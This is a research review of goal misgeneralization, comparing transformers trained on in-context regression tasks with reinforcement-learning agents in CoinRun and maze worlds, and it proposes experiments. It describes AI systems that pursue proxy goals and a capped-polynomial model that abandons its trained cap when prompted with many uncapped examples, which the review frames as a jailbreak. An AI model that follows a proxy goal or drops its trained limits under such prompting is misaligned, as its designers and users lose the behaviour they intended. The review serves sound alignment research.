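Hill and colleagues ran a second version of their main experiment in which the inputs covered all 20 dimensions but the training weight vectors lay in a 10-dimensional subspace. They report nearly identical results and draw the same conclusions. For the coherent-alternative test, however, this version is quite different because its training distribution, unlike the main experiment's, suggests a specific wrong rule.

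A learner that knows the weight vector lies in the subspace can discard the part of each input outside it, since that part never affects the target. It then needs only 10 examples to find the weights. This rule is least squares on inputs projected onto the subspace. It failed to explain the first version, but in the second it is the optimal predictor for the training tasks. If the true weights lie outside the subspace, the rule is still well defined, but Bayes-optimality determines its predictions only for the first ten examples. After that, no weight vector in the subspace fits noise-free data exactly, so the sequence has zero probability under the training distribution.

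Some of the evidence fits this restricted rule. When Hill and colleagues set the training subspace to 5, 10 or 15 dimensions, the network's error on training-like tasks levelled off after as many examples as the subspace had dimensions, so the network had learned to use the restriction. They also estimated the weight vector implied by its predictions. The part inside the training subspace had an average length of 0.35, while the part outside, which would be zero under the restricted rule, averaged only 0.04.

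However, these lengths are hard to interpret. Weight vectors drawn from the training tasks would have an average length of about 3.1, so 0.35 is surprisingly small for a network that predicts such tasks well. The description of the test doesn't specify whether the prompts came from tasks inside the subspace. The ratio between the two lengths fits the restricted rule, but would also fit a network that gave weak and mostly useless answers inside the subspace.

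The errors could decide the matter. If the true weights lie entirely outside the subspace, the restricted rule tries to explain the targets with irrelevant parts of the inputs. Its average squared error can be calculated for more than 11 examples:

error = 10 + 100/(n − 11)

Here n is the number of examples. The restricted rule's error is 110 after 12 examples and about 13.4 after 40, whereas always predicting zero would give 10. A network that followed this rule should therefore do worst soon after the tenth example and then slowly recover, but never do better on average than always predicting zero. There would be no reason to expect this curve from a network that had broken down.

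Hill and colleagues report large errors on these tasks, which grow gradually as a task moves out of the subspace. Both results would occur if the network followed the restricted rule, but many kinds of breakdown would also produce them. The network also doesn't reach the near-zero error that the rule would achieve on training tasks. The network could therefore be following the restricted rule or breaking down, and comparing its predictions with the rule's on the same prompts would be an easy way to find out.

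### When theory predicts that learners will cope

Some learners can handle tasks that had zero probability in training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) proves this for linear attention trained on weight vectors from several separate subspaces. If the prompts are long enough, the trained layer also does well on weight vectors that combine directions from different subspaces.

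This is partly because linear attention is too simple to learn anything narrower. Its predictions imply a weight vector proportional to the sum of each input times its target, transformed by a fixed matrix. Its expected squared error therefore depends on the task distribution only through the average squares and products of the task weights, so two distributions with the same averages give the same expected error.

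In the earlier example with w = 1 and w = −1, the average of w² is 1, as it is for the standard normal distribution of intended tasks, so a linear attention layer would learn the same rule from either set of tasks. With eight examples per prompt, a noise variance of 0.25 and inputs from a standard normal distribution, the best such layer multiplies the average of xy by about 0.78. Given eight examples at x = 1 with a mean y of 0.3, it would estimate w as 0.23, while the discrete predictor would estimate 1.00. The layer therefore can't fail by following the discrete predictor.

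Deeper transformers can specialize to their training tasks even when those tasks span the whole space. A list of 32 random vectors almost certainly spans all 8 dimensions, yet the networks that Raventós and colleagues trained on such lists failed on new tasks. But larger models don't always specialize. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) trained GPT-2, the same type of transformer, on tasks built from three nonlinear functions, with each task using only one of them. The model also had low error on mixtures of the three, whereas a fully specialized learner would have fit a single function to each mixture. For linear attention, the same paper relates the error to the angle between the covariances of the training and test tasks, which measures how much the two sets vary in the same directions.

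Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a more general result that nearly separates the two kinds of failure. They consider a transformer whose outputs have a limit of ±R, and whose true functions stay within the same limit. Its error on a new distribution of tasks, apart from unavoidable noise, is at most

4R · √((χ² + 1) · E) + 2B

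E is the amount by which the transformer's error on the training distribution exceeds the optimum. χ² measures how much more common some tasks are in testing than they were in training. B is the error that the optimal predictor for the training tasks would make on the test tasks. The first term therefore limits the error from imitating that predictor imperfectly, and the second limits the error from that predictor being wrong for the new tasks. If a failure came almost entirely from the second term, the transformer would be competently following the wrong rule.

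More training can shrink E, and therefore the first term, but the amount needed depends on the shift. If all the test tasks belong to a group that made up 1% of training tasks, χ² + 1 is 100, and the first term is ten times as large as without a shift. If the group made up one task in 10,000, the term is a hundred times as large. Ma and colleagues also prove that a large enough transformer with enough data can make E as small as desired, and that in the regression problems they study, B shrinks at the best possible rate as the number of examples grows. In their experiments, a trained transformer's error hardly changed under a moderate shift.

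If the group never appeared in training, χ² is infinite and the bound is uninformative. This happens when a network trained on a finite list of tasks is tested on tasks from a normal distribution, and when test inputs or weights lie outside the training subspace. The theorem can't be used to predict whether such a network will keep following the rule that suited its training, as the networks with short task lists appear to, or break down, as the network with restricted inputs seems to have done.

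## Whether a known optimum reveals the intended goal

The best predictor for a regression task can be calculated only after someone has specified the task distribution. Raventós and colleagues derive both of their reference predictors from one general formula:

ŵ = ∫ w · p(w) · L(w) dw / ∫ p(w) · L(w) dw

L(w) is the probability of the observed targets if w is the true task, and p(w) is how common w is. The examples and the noise level determine L(w), but the designer has to choose p(w). The discrete and ridge predictors result from different choices of p(w). The claim that an aligned model would follow the ridge predictor therefore assumes that the designer wants the model to handle normally distributed tasks, which the calculation can't show.

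### Three designers and one prompt

Suppose three designers look at the earlier prompt, which has eight examples at x = 1, a mean y of 0.3 and a noise variance of 0.25. The first expects weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the best estimate of w is 0.29. The second expects smaller weights, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the best estimate is 0.17. The third is building a radio receiver for a signal that is always +1 or −1, so the best estimate is 1.00. All three calculations are correct, so a network that estimates 1.00 can be ideal for the third designer even though it fails the first.

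More evidence settles only part of this disagreement. With 80 examples and the same mean, the first two estimates become 0.30 and 0.28, but the third is still 1.00, because the third designer has ruled out every value except 1 and −1.

The optimum also depends on the loss. If, given the examples, w = 1 has a probability of 60% and w = −1 has a probability of 40%, the best prediction at x = 1 under squared error is 0.2. Under absolute error, it is the median of the possible targets, which is about 0.52.

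Raventós and colleagues had a natural candidate for the intended distribution, since they drew the listed tasks from the same normal distribution. Networks trained on long lists came close to ridge regression, the best predictor for that source distribution, although they were trained only on tasks from the list. The same happened when the source was a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme weights, and the networks came close to the best predictor for that distribution. This counts as success only if the designer wanted the network to learn the source distribution. An engineer whose receiver had to recognize 32,768 known signal patterns would want the network to exploit the list, and would consider its resemblance to ridge regression a fault.

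### When the better-trained network fails

If a designer does want the network to learn the source distribution, minimizing the training loss works against that goal. Networks trained on short task lists came close to the training optimum but failed on new tasks. Those trained on long lists succeeded on new tasks but had a higher training loss. Similarity between the two task distributions can't explain this success, because the discrete predictor for the same long list still did much worse on new tasks.

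This complicates the use of regression to study inner alignment. A network whose objective perfectly matched the training objective would learn the discrete predictor. Grading networks by their distance from the training optimum would therefore give the best grades to networks that fail on new tasks.

By contrast, Langosco and colleagues describe moving right in CoinRun as perfectly correlated with the intended objective in training. An agent earns 10 points for touching the coin whether it was looking for the coin or just running to the right, so the reward doesn't favour either goal. Pursuing the intended goal loses the agent no reward in training, and information other than reward may be enough to favour that goal. For example, Armstrong and colleagues let an agent continue learning, without reward information, on levels where the coin was elsewhere. This agent went back for the coin in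 a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

The two cases differ because the regression task, w, is hidden from the learner. When a mouse can see the cheese, taking the shortest path to it is the best policy in every maze. This policy performs as well as any other in training even if the cheese is always in the corner. A regression learner has to estimate w, and the best estimator for one set of tasks is usually not the best for another. The ridge predictor does slightly worse on the listed tasks because it also allows for tasks that training never contains. This explanation is a reconstruction that combines the regression results with a distinction between visible and hidden levels from reinforcement-learning theory.

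### Goal misgeneralization or faithful learning

Arguably, a network that follows the discrete predictor has learned what it was trained to do. Raventós and colleagues define the training loss as an average over the training tasks, so the choice of tasks is part of the objective. They describe the tasks in ordinary pretraining data as a "limited and unrepresentative subsample" of the tasks a model should be able to learn. If a designer trains on such a subsample and gets the best predictor for it, the mistake is in the data. The case then resembles specification gaming, where the system also does what its training rewards.

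In-context regression also leaves less to explain than CoinRun does. With a short list, the discrete predictor has the lower loss, so a network can learn it without an inductive bias towards it.

As noted earlier, the discrete predictor has a false belief rather than a wrong goal, which also supports this side. Correcting its list of tasks would fix it, whereas the agent with a biased reward model in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* could become more dangerous as its model of the environment improved.

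The opposing argument starts from the fact that the standard demonstrations also relied on unrepresentative data. The CoinRun agent never saw a coin away from the wall during training. If a gap in the training data ruled out goal misgeneralization, CoinRun would not be an example of it. Shah and colleagues require correct feedback, and every target the regression network received was correct.

They don't require equal training performance either. In their account, misgeneralization can occur when two settings of a network's weights both perform well in training but differ in the test. The ridge and discrete predictors meet the training condition in the example with two training tasks, since their training losses are nearly the same after eight examples. Langosco and colleagues also discuss proxies that do better in training than the intended goal. They cite earlier work in which agents with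 limited experience or computation often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy, and they compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants.

The disagreement is over whether the choice of training tasks belongs to the specification. When the list of training tasks is very short, faithful learning seems the better description. Training only on w = 1 and w = −1 provides no evidence that any other task exists, so it would be strange to count a failure to estimate 0.3 as the network's error. The failure still matters in practice, because designers often can't sample the tasks they care about. But it doesn't capture what is most puzzling about CoinRun, where training could have produced the intended goal with no loss of reward and didn't. Regression would be closer to CoinRun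 if training included a few tasks on which the discrete rule fails, so that the intended behaviour scored slightly better than that rule.

### Distinguishing levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a mathematical account of near-ties like this in reinforcement learning. A level is one layout of the environment, such as a maze with the cheese in a certain place. For example, the true goal might be to reach the cheese and the proxy to reach the top left corner.

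A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best true return. When the cheese is elsewhere, for example, the mouse can go to the corner and stay there. The definition requires only one such policy because others may pick up the cheese on the way.

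The definitions are deliberately one-sided, since they depend only on whether training on a level can discourage the proxy. If walls stop the mouse from reaching the cheese, the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because every policy gets no reward and training can't favour one over another.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. The danger of goal misgeneralization is greatest when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

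### Two theorems

The first theorem concerns standard training, which maximizes average return. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training ends with some policy whose average return is within ε of the highest possible. If α is no larger than ε, at least one such policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best true return there.

The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy everywhere and, in distinguishing levels, does so in a way that loses more than C. The policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its training average falls by at most α. If α and ε are both 0.01, β is 1 and C is 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 in deployment.

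This theorem shows that such a policy exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. The analysis omits inductive bias, so the result can't be used to predict when goal misgeneralization will happen.

The second theorem concerns a different training objective, minimax regret. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the policy's return. During training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to keep that regret low. The theorem states that any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable also has a true return in deployment within ε of the best possible, whatever the values of α and β.

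This follows because the agent can see the level, so some policy is optimal in every level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum loses at most ε in any level. The first theorem limits only the average loss in training, and a large loss in a few rare levels barely changes that average.

Both theorems assume finitely many levels, states and actions, and an agent that sees the whole level. The second also assumes that the adversary finds the worst levels, though the paper proves a weaker guarantee for an imperfect adversary. The designer doesn't need to know the proxy, but must be able to train on the distinguishing levels the adversary finds and give the correct reward there. The researchers acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. With minimax-regret training, the designer therefore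 doesn't have to choose how common each level should be, but still has to define success in each one.

### What happened in the grid worlds

The same researchers tested both kinds of training in three grid worlds based on the games Langosco and colleagues used. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and going to the dish was the proxy. They gave the dish six of the nine input channels to encourage the agent to rely on it. In the third, ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with zero and 100% for comparison.

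With standard training, agents misgeneralized in the corner and key worlds until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, 1% was enough to prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues found that 2% helped greatly in CoinRun, so the share needed varies considerably between environments.

The minimax-regret methods usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. One method stores levels where the agent has high regret and trains on them again. ACCEL, a more advanced method, also makes small edits to them. In the corner world, both worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret values worked in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When edits could create distinguishing levels, it worked without any in the original training distribution.

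Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return for each level. The researchers computed this return from shortest paths, and in the key world they also checked 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests. Without this calculation, the methods had to estimate the best return from the highest return the agent had earned in a level. In the key world, agents seldom earned a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimates were poor, and ACCEL did worse than standard training.

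The researchers also checked that low scores came from a wrong goal rather than incompetence. The agents did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels where their true return was low, their proxy return was high. Much longer standard training made agents in the dish world slightly more robust. More training has the opposite effect on regression networks with short task lists, because it brings them closer to the discrete predictor.

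### Minimax regret when the task is hidden

An appendix to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* extends the second theorem to agents that can't see the level. Such agents may be unable to achieve zero regret on every level, so the guarantee becomes ε + g, where g is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable average regret in deployment.

Regression illustrates this simply, although it has infinitely many possible tasks and so falls outside the theorem's assumptions. Suppose a learner sees one example at x = 1 and must predict y at x = 1 again. Least squares uses the observed y as its estimate of w, so its expected error beyond the unavoidable noise is 0.25, whatever w is. If w can be any number, no predictor has a lower worst-case error. The ridge predictor's average error is 0.20 when w is drawn from the intended normal distribution, so g is 0.25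 − 0.20 = 0.05.

An adversary that could choose any w would therefore push the learner towards least squares instead of ridge regression. With eight examples the difference shrinks to about 0.001, so it would hardly matter in practice. Which tasks the adversary can choose matters much more. If it could choose only w = 1 or w = −1, minimax-regret training would lead to the discrete predictor.

### One training task in a thousand

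The idea behind the first theorem also applies to the two-task example. The following illustration is not a result from the paper. Suppose that one training sequence in a thousand comes from a third task, w = 0.3, and that the rest are split equally between w = 1 and w = −1.

A predictor that ignores the third task still does almost perfectly on the other two. On a sequence from the third task, w = 0.3, after eight examples at x = 1 with a mean y of 0.3, it predicts 1.00 and has a squared error of 0.49 against the true function. Only one sequence in a thousand comes from this task, so ignoring it adds about 0.0005 to the average loss. This is an increase of about 0.2%, since the noise alone contributes 0.25.

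The best predictor for all three tasks is the discrete predictor, except that it also multiplies each task's weight by the task's share of the training sequences, then rescales the weights to add up to one. For the same eight examples, it gives 0.42. These examples are about 2,500 times as likely under w = 0.3 as under w = 1, but w = 1 is about 500 times as common in training, so the final odds are only 5 to 1 in favour of w = 0.3. Because the best predictor can't always identify the rare task, it avoids only about 0.0003 of the 0.0005.

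An experimenter watching the training loss would not notice such a small difference. In a batch of 256 sequences, noise makes the average squared error at a single position vary by about 0.02, roughly forty times the error added by ignoring the rare task. About three quarters of such batches would not contain that task.

That doesn't mean a network would ignore it. A standard run by Raventós and colleagues has 128 million sequences. About 128,000 of them would come from w = 0.3, and the error on each would be large. Whether this is enough depends on the network and the training procedure, as it did in the grid worlds.

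The rare task also reverses the training signal. With only w = 1 and w = −1, the loss favours the rule that fails on w = 0.3, but adding the third task gives a very small advantage to a rule that can handle it. An experimenter could go further and draw one sequence in a thousand from the intended normal distribution. The best predictor would still have a formula, and would behave like the discrete predictor on sequences that fit the list and like ridge regression on those that clearly don't. A network that used the discrete predictor for both would follow a nearly optimal proxy, as in the theorem.

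### The two testbeds compared

Regression has a smaller advantage over reinforcement learning in known optima and training time than its advocates might expect. The best return in a small maze can also be computed exactly. A training run in the grid worlds took between 40 and 110 minutes on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, while a standard regression run took about four hours on a TPU v2-8. The hardware is too different for a direct comparison, but the grid-world runs are short enough to repeat many times. Regression does provide more detail about the optimum, because a formula gives the best output on every prompt rather than only a maximum score for a whole level.

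| | In-context regression | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Known optimum | Exact prediction for every prompt, once someone has chosen the task distribution | Exact best return in small grid worlds, but no formula for CoinRun |
| Tie in training | Not with a short task list, where the wrong rule scores better; a near-tie if training includes rare tasks | Exact in CoinRun; a near-tie when distinguishing levels are rare |
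| Separate evidence of competence | Limited to how predictions compare with reference rules | Avoiding obstacles, finding paths and earning a high proxy return |
| Action over time | None, since predictions don't affect later inputs | Yes, and agents can change their own environment |
| Access to internals | Full; the clearest result is a gradient step in single-layer networks | Full; in one maze agent, some channels track the cheese |
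| Cost of one run | About 4 hours on a TPU v2-8 | 40 to 110 minutes on an A100 in the grid worlds; about 40 GPU hours for some maze agents in the original games |

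## Regression tasks with a rule added that the model can break

Wilcoxson, Svendgård and colleagues (2024) say in *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning* that linear functions and similar toy problems are "too unstructured" to capture alignment or jailbreaking (getting a model to do what its training taught it to refuse). A linear regression learner can be inaccurate, but there is nothing it is supposed to refuse. The researchers therefore switched to polynomials and put a limit on the answers.

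### Capping a polynomial

Their functions take a single input x between −1 and 1 and add up Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family whose values also stay between −1 and 1 on that interval:

p(x) = c₀T₀(x) + c₁T₁(x) + … + c_b T_b(x)

The coefficients come from a standard normal distribution, and the highest degree, b, is a random whole number from 0 to 11. Fitting p(x) is still linear regression, because p(x) is a weighted sum of known functions of x.

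A six-layer transformer with about 1.2 million parameters learned to predict these polynomials from examples. It did better than least squares or ridge regression when given few examples, but least squares did better with many, since it can recover a degree-11 polynomial exactly from 12 noise-free examples.

Wilcoxson and colleagues replaced the target p(x) with min(p(x), 0.5) as a stand-in for refusal. They compared this to answering questions only if the answer isn't too toxic.

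Wilcoxson and colleagues first tested the cap without further training, by giving the transformer prompts with capped examples, which it had never seen. Its predictions for points above the cap improved as examples accumulated. But where examples were sparse, such as near the ends of the interval, the transformer could go back to uncapped answers. The researchers conclude that it had not truly learned the new behaviour.

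One would expect this from a learner that can only fit polynomials. A degree-11 polynomial can follow a flat top fairly closely where there are many examples, then rise again where there are none. The transformer also predicted points below the cap less accurately when the examples were capped, as it might if it were fitting one smooth curve to a shape with corners.

Wilcoxson and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on the capped task for 150,000 steps, with a heavy extra penalty for predictions above the cap. Their reported results are for a smaller, four-layer model. It learned to cap its answers, but the more uncapped examples they put in its prompt, the more likely it was to give an uncapped answer for a point above the cap. Language models show a similar weakness when a prompt contains many examples of behaviour they should refuse. Wilcoxson and colleagues acknowledge as a core limitation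 that they have not shown their results are relevant to language models beyond such parallels.

### Goal, constraint or function

Mathematically, min(p(x), 0.5) is just another function of x. The same formula could describe a sensor that can't read above 0.5, and nobody would say that the sensor refuses to give higher readings.

The return to uncapped answers may also be a reasonable inference. The fine-tuning task caps the y-values, so its prompts presumably contained only capped examples. There, "never go above 0.5" and "continue the function in the examples" usually give the same answer. After an example with y = 0.9, the two rules can give different answers, because no capped function could have produced that example. An ideal learner that gave uncapped functions any nonzero probability would drop the cap after one such example.

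If the designer wanted the cap to hold regardless of the examples, this failure resembles goal misgeneralization. The model can still fit polynomials, but it follows a rule that agreed with the intended one in training. Wilcoxson and colleagues present the result as a jailbreak, so the comparison to goal misgeneralization is this report's interpretation.

One would want evidence that the network computes p(x) and then limits it before calling the cap a constraint. Twelve examples below the cap are enough to determine the whole polynomial, so the network could in principle compute that p(x) is 1.2 while answering 0.5. If a linear probe could recover 1.2 from the network's activations, the cap would look like a limit on an otherwise intact prediction, but the paper reports no such test.

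Evidence of a goal would be harder to get from the polynomial learner than from a maze agent. If the maze agent finds a new route to the corner when the walls change, that is evidence that it is heading for the corner. The polynomial learner can stay within the cap only by outputting a number no higher than 0.5, so researchers can't watch it reach the same end by different means.

The cap also makes the best prediction harder to calculate. Suppose the examples leave p(x) equally likely to be 0.3 or 1.1. The best uncapped prediction under squared error is 0.7, and capping it gives 0.5. But the capped target is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, so the best prediction is 0.4. The extra penalty in fine-tuning would change the best prediction again. Wilcoxson and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with ridge regression and with always predicting zero, neither of which is optimal for the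 capped task.

### Two classes that fit the same examples

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on two classes of linear regression tasks in *In-Context Occam's Razor*. All d weights were random in the complex class, while in the simple class only the first half were random and the rest were zero. The training sequences had no noise, and each was equally likely to come from either class. The value of d was 10 or 20.

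Suppose d is 10 and a prompt contains five to nine examples from a simple task. Least squares on the first five coordinates of x fits the examples perfectly. Least squares on all ten coordinates also fits them perfectly, using the shortest of the many weight vectors that do. The two methods usually make different predictions for a new x. The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the five-coordinate method. On prompts from complex tasks, they were closer to those of the ten-coordinate method, so the transformer had learned to use both.

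The Bayes-optimal weight vector is a weighted average:

ŵ = q · w_simple + (1 − q) · w_complex

Here q is the probability, given the examples, that the task is simple. With d = 2 and the single example (1, 1) → 1, the simple rule estimates the weights as (1, 0) and the complex rule as (0.5, 0.5). The prior variance of y is 1 under the simple class and 2 under the complex class, which makes y = 1 slightly more likely under the simple class, so q = 0.52. For the new input (0, 1), the simple rule predicts 0, the complex rule predicts 0.5, and the optimal prediction is 0.24.

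With d = 10, five examples also leave some doubt about the class, but a sixth removes that doubt because a complex task has zero probability of producing a sixth noise-free example that exactly fits the five weights estimated from the first five. Both rules still fit the data, but q is now 1. Deora and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for large d by comparing the likelihoods of the two classes.

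They call the transformer's behaviour Occam's razor, after the principle of preferring the simplest adequate explanation. But this preference depends on the training tasks. A transformer trained only on complex tasks used the ten-input rule even when the prompt came from a simple task.

The ambiguous prompt resembles CoinRun's training levels, which fit both "get the coin" and "move right". But the transformer was trained on many such prompts with the correct next answer, so it could learn how to choose between the rules, while no CoinRun training level let the agent learn how to choose between the two goals. Both regression rules are also intended, since each is correct for its own class.

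The researchers also measured the transformer's distance only from the two least-squares rules, not from their optimal average. Their results therefore can't show whether the transformer weighs the rules correctly when both classes are still plausible.

Their experiments with Markov chains give a closer parallel to a proxy goal. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next symbol's probabilities depend on the most recent symbols, here the last one in the simple class and the last three in the complex class. As the share of simple sequences in training rose, it became harder for the transformer to learn the complex rule, and it tended to use the simple rule for complex sequences too, as a proxy that worked on most of the training data.

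### What a convincing experiment would contain

The experiments so far suggest six requirements for demonstrating goal misgeneralization in a regression task. This list is reconstructed from those experiments, and no single paper sets it out as a standard.

- Two rules tie in training, so that lower loss doesn't explain why the network learned the wrong one.
- The researchers choose the intended rule before training.
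- They measure competence separately from which rule the network follows.
- They name a coherent alternative before testing and calculate its predictions.
- They repeat the training with several random seeds.
- They can switch the network from one rule to the other by changing something inside it.

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, studied a similar problem in classification instead of regression. They trained transformers to label photographs as landbirds or waterbirds. The intended rule was to go by the bird, but going by the background would also have given the right label in 90% of the training examples. Over five training runs, models trained the standard way were considerably less accurate on the mismatched group they handled worst than on photographs with matching backgrounds.

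Accuracy on photographs whose background matches the label is some evidence of competence. But with only two labels, every wrong answer on a mismatched photograph is also the answer the background suggests, so accuracy can't show whether the model followed the background or was wrong for another reason. In regression, a wrong prediction could instead fit neither rule. Standard training also led the model to ignore the examples in its prompt, because they all came from the same task, so its errors were hardly a failure of in-context learning.

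The random seed can affect whether a network has learned a general rule by the end of training, so a single run can be misleading. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on a finite list of Markov chains. A network could identify which listed chain had produced a sequence, much as the discrete predictor identifies a task, or estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for new chains. With 94 chains, near the threshold between these outcomes, they trained 64 networks that differed only in their seeds. Some learned the general rule fairly early, while others had still not learned it after 50,000 steps.

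Gibson and colleagues also changed the networks' internal activity. Networks that had memorized the list summarized each sequence in a task vector, a set of activations that identifies the chain. When the researchers replaced one chain's vector with another's, the network predicted the next symbol using the second chain's probabilities. This match with a specific chain is strong evidence that the network uses the vector to identify the chain. But the replacement only changed which chain on its list the network used. It did not switch the network from memorizing to generalizing.

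Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tried a similar intervention in regression. They divided 16 input dimensions into four groups and made each task depend on only one group. In a trained 12-layer transformer, the activity at layer 5 formed a separate cluster for each group. Replacing this activity with the average for another group raised the error.

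That could mean the network had switched to the wrong group, or that the intervention had damaged it. If it had switched completely, its average squared error near the end of a 20-example prompt should be about 5.1, compared with 4 for always predicting zero. Comparing its predictions with those of the wrong group's regression would be a better test. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a search for task vectors in three-layer transformers trained on linear and sinusoidal regression, and researchers could try the same comparison on those models.

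| Study | Tie in training | Intended rule | Measure of competence | Named alternative | Repeated runs | Internal switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | No, the discrete rule has lower loss | Ridge predictor | Distance from reference rules | Discrete predictor | Four task lists per length in one experiment, with the same initial weights | No |
| Wilcoxson and colleagues | Possible, but not by design | Cap at 0.5 | Error below the cap, without fine-tuning | Uncapped polynomial | None reported | None reported |
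| Deora and colleagues | Only within a prompt | Each rule is right for its class | Performance on both classes | The other class's rule | None reported for regression | None reported |
| Han and colleagues | No | Each rule is right for its group | Error compared with theoretical limits | Rules for the other groups | Five seeds | Attempted, but judged only by error |
| Gibson and colleagues | No, memorizing has lower loss | General rule, if the designer wants new chains to work | Distance from four predictors | Memorizing rule | 64 seeds near the threshold | Between memorized chains only |
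| Harutyunyan and colleagues | Near-tie | Classify by the bird | Accuracy with matching backgrounds | Classify by the background | Five runs | No, they changed the training data |

None of these studies combines a tie in training with a successful switch between the intended rule and its alternative.

### A possible experiment

The capped polynomials could be adapted to meet all six requirements. In this hypothetical design, each prompt starts with two markers, A and B, which are always both on or both off in training. The targets are capped when the markers are on. The researchers decide in advance that A is the signal for the cap, but make B easier to detect, for example by giving it a larger value in the input. "Cap when A is on" and "cap when B is on" have the same training loss.

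In the test, A is on and B is off. If p(x) is 1.2, the intended rule caps the answer at 0.5 and the alternative gives 1.2. Both rules give the same answers when p(x) is below 0.5, so accuracy there measures competence separately from which rule the network follows. A network that stayed accurate below the cap and kept predicting p(x) above it would be following B. If it became inaccurate everywhere, it would have lost the ability to do the regression.

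If one network in ten followed B, the researchers would need 29 training runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that did. Training the base model in the polynomial study took about 21 hours on a GeForce RTX 3090 GPU, so 29 runs of that length would take about 25 days on one GPU.

To make the internal switch, the researchers would have to route the network's signal for A to the part that normally uses B. Turning on the signal for B would not be enough, since that would only give the network a false representation of its input. If, after this rerouting, the network capped its answers whenever A was on, regardless of B, and stayed accurate below the cap, the researchers would have changed its rule without damaging its ability to do regression. That would partly answer the objection that a regression network has no objective to redirect.

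## What small regression models can say about larger systems

If the experiment with two markers worked, it would demonstrate goal misgeneralization in a network with about a million parameters that outputs only numbers. That result could help answer a question about language models only if they share the relevant features with the small network. Fruit flies, for example, are useful for studying inheritance because they have genes, but not for studying lungs, which they lack.

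### What a model organism is for

*Model Organisms of Misalignment* gives a scientific and a political reason for building model organisms. The scientific reason is to find out what causes a failure, how likely it is and which remedies work. The political reason is to supply evidence strong enough for AI companies and governments to agree on expensive measures, such as a pause in building larger models. The post compares this to the response to ozone depletion, where scientific agreement helped bring about the Montreal Protocol.

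Regression is most useful for studying what causes misalignment. The post recommends a "phase diagram" showing how factors in training change the chance of misalignment. Raventós and colleagues have roughly drawn one for regression. Their factors are the number of tasks and the amount of data, and a threshold separates the two rules.

Regression is only partly useful for testing remedies. Researchers can try remedies that act on the training data, the loss or the weights, such as more varied tasks or stronger weight decay. They can also test whether interpretability tools find a rule that they already know is there. But the post also proposes testing red teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour, and methods for supervising models that are hard to supervise. Regression is less suited to these tests because a regression learner writes nothing that a supervisor could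 misjudge.

Regression is weak political evidence because nobody disputes that a network trained on 32 tasks can fail on a 33rd. Better demonstrations may not persuade people either. In the discussion under *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, one reader predicted that AI developers would dismiss every example as "not real misalignment", and listed CoinRun among the examples they had already ignored.

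The post also ranks demonstrations by how much researchers did to cause the failure. At the lowest level, they trained or prompted the model to misbehave. At the second, they chose a setup that makes the failure likely. At the third, the model misbehaves in ordinary training, and at the fourth, in training designed to prevent the failure. A regression network that learns the discrete predictor from a short list is probably at the second level, since nobody trained it to fail but the researchers chose the short list. That puts it above many misaligned language models, but the ranking doesn't measure how closely a model resembles the systems researchers worry about.

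Another reader proposed an experiment much like the regression ones. Researchers would train GPT-4 on very easy maths problems with correct answers. This data fits both "answer as well as possible" and "answer as a seventh-grader would, mistakes included", so researchers would test the model on harder problems to see which rule it had learned. They could measure how strongly training favours one rule by checking how much extra training it takes to make the other equally likely. A sceptic replied that studying a model after this extra training reveals little about what it would do without it.

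The same measurement would be easy in the two-marker design. Experimenters could turn on marker A without B in one training prompt in 10,000, then in one in 1,000, and so on, until half of the networks followed A. The share of such prompts needed would measure how strongly training favours B. The sceptic's objection matters less here, because the question is what training favours, not what the network wants.

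### Shared and missing parts

The usual argument for applying results from small regression models to language models is that both are transformers, and that language models start their training the way regression models are trained, using gradient descent to predict the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. Researchers can also vary factors that exist at any scale, such as the diversity of the training data.

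Comparing different kinds of systems gives a better argument. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* acknowledges that the causes of misalignment in an organism may differ from those in practice, and recommends looking for explanations that hold across many organisms made in different ways. In regression, CoinRun and the mazes, too little variety in training led to the unintended rule, and more variety helped. The match is imperfect because the two rules tie in CoinRun but not in regression with a short list. Still, a cause that appears in both prediction and reinforcement learning is more likely to appear in a third kind of system.

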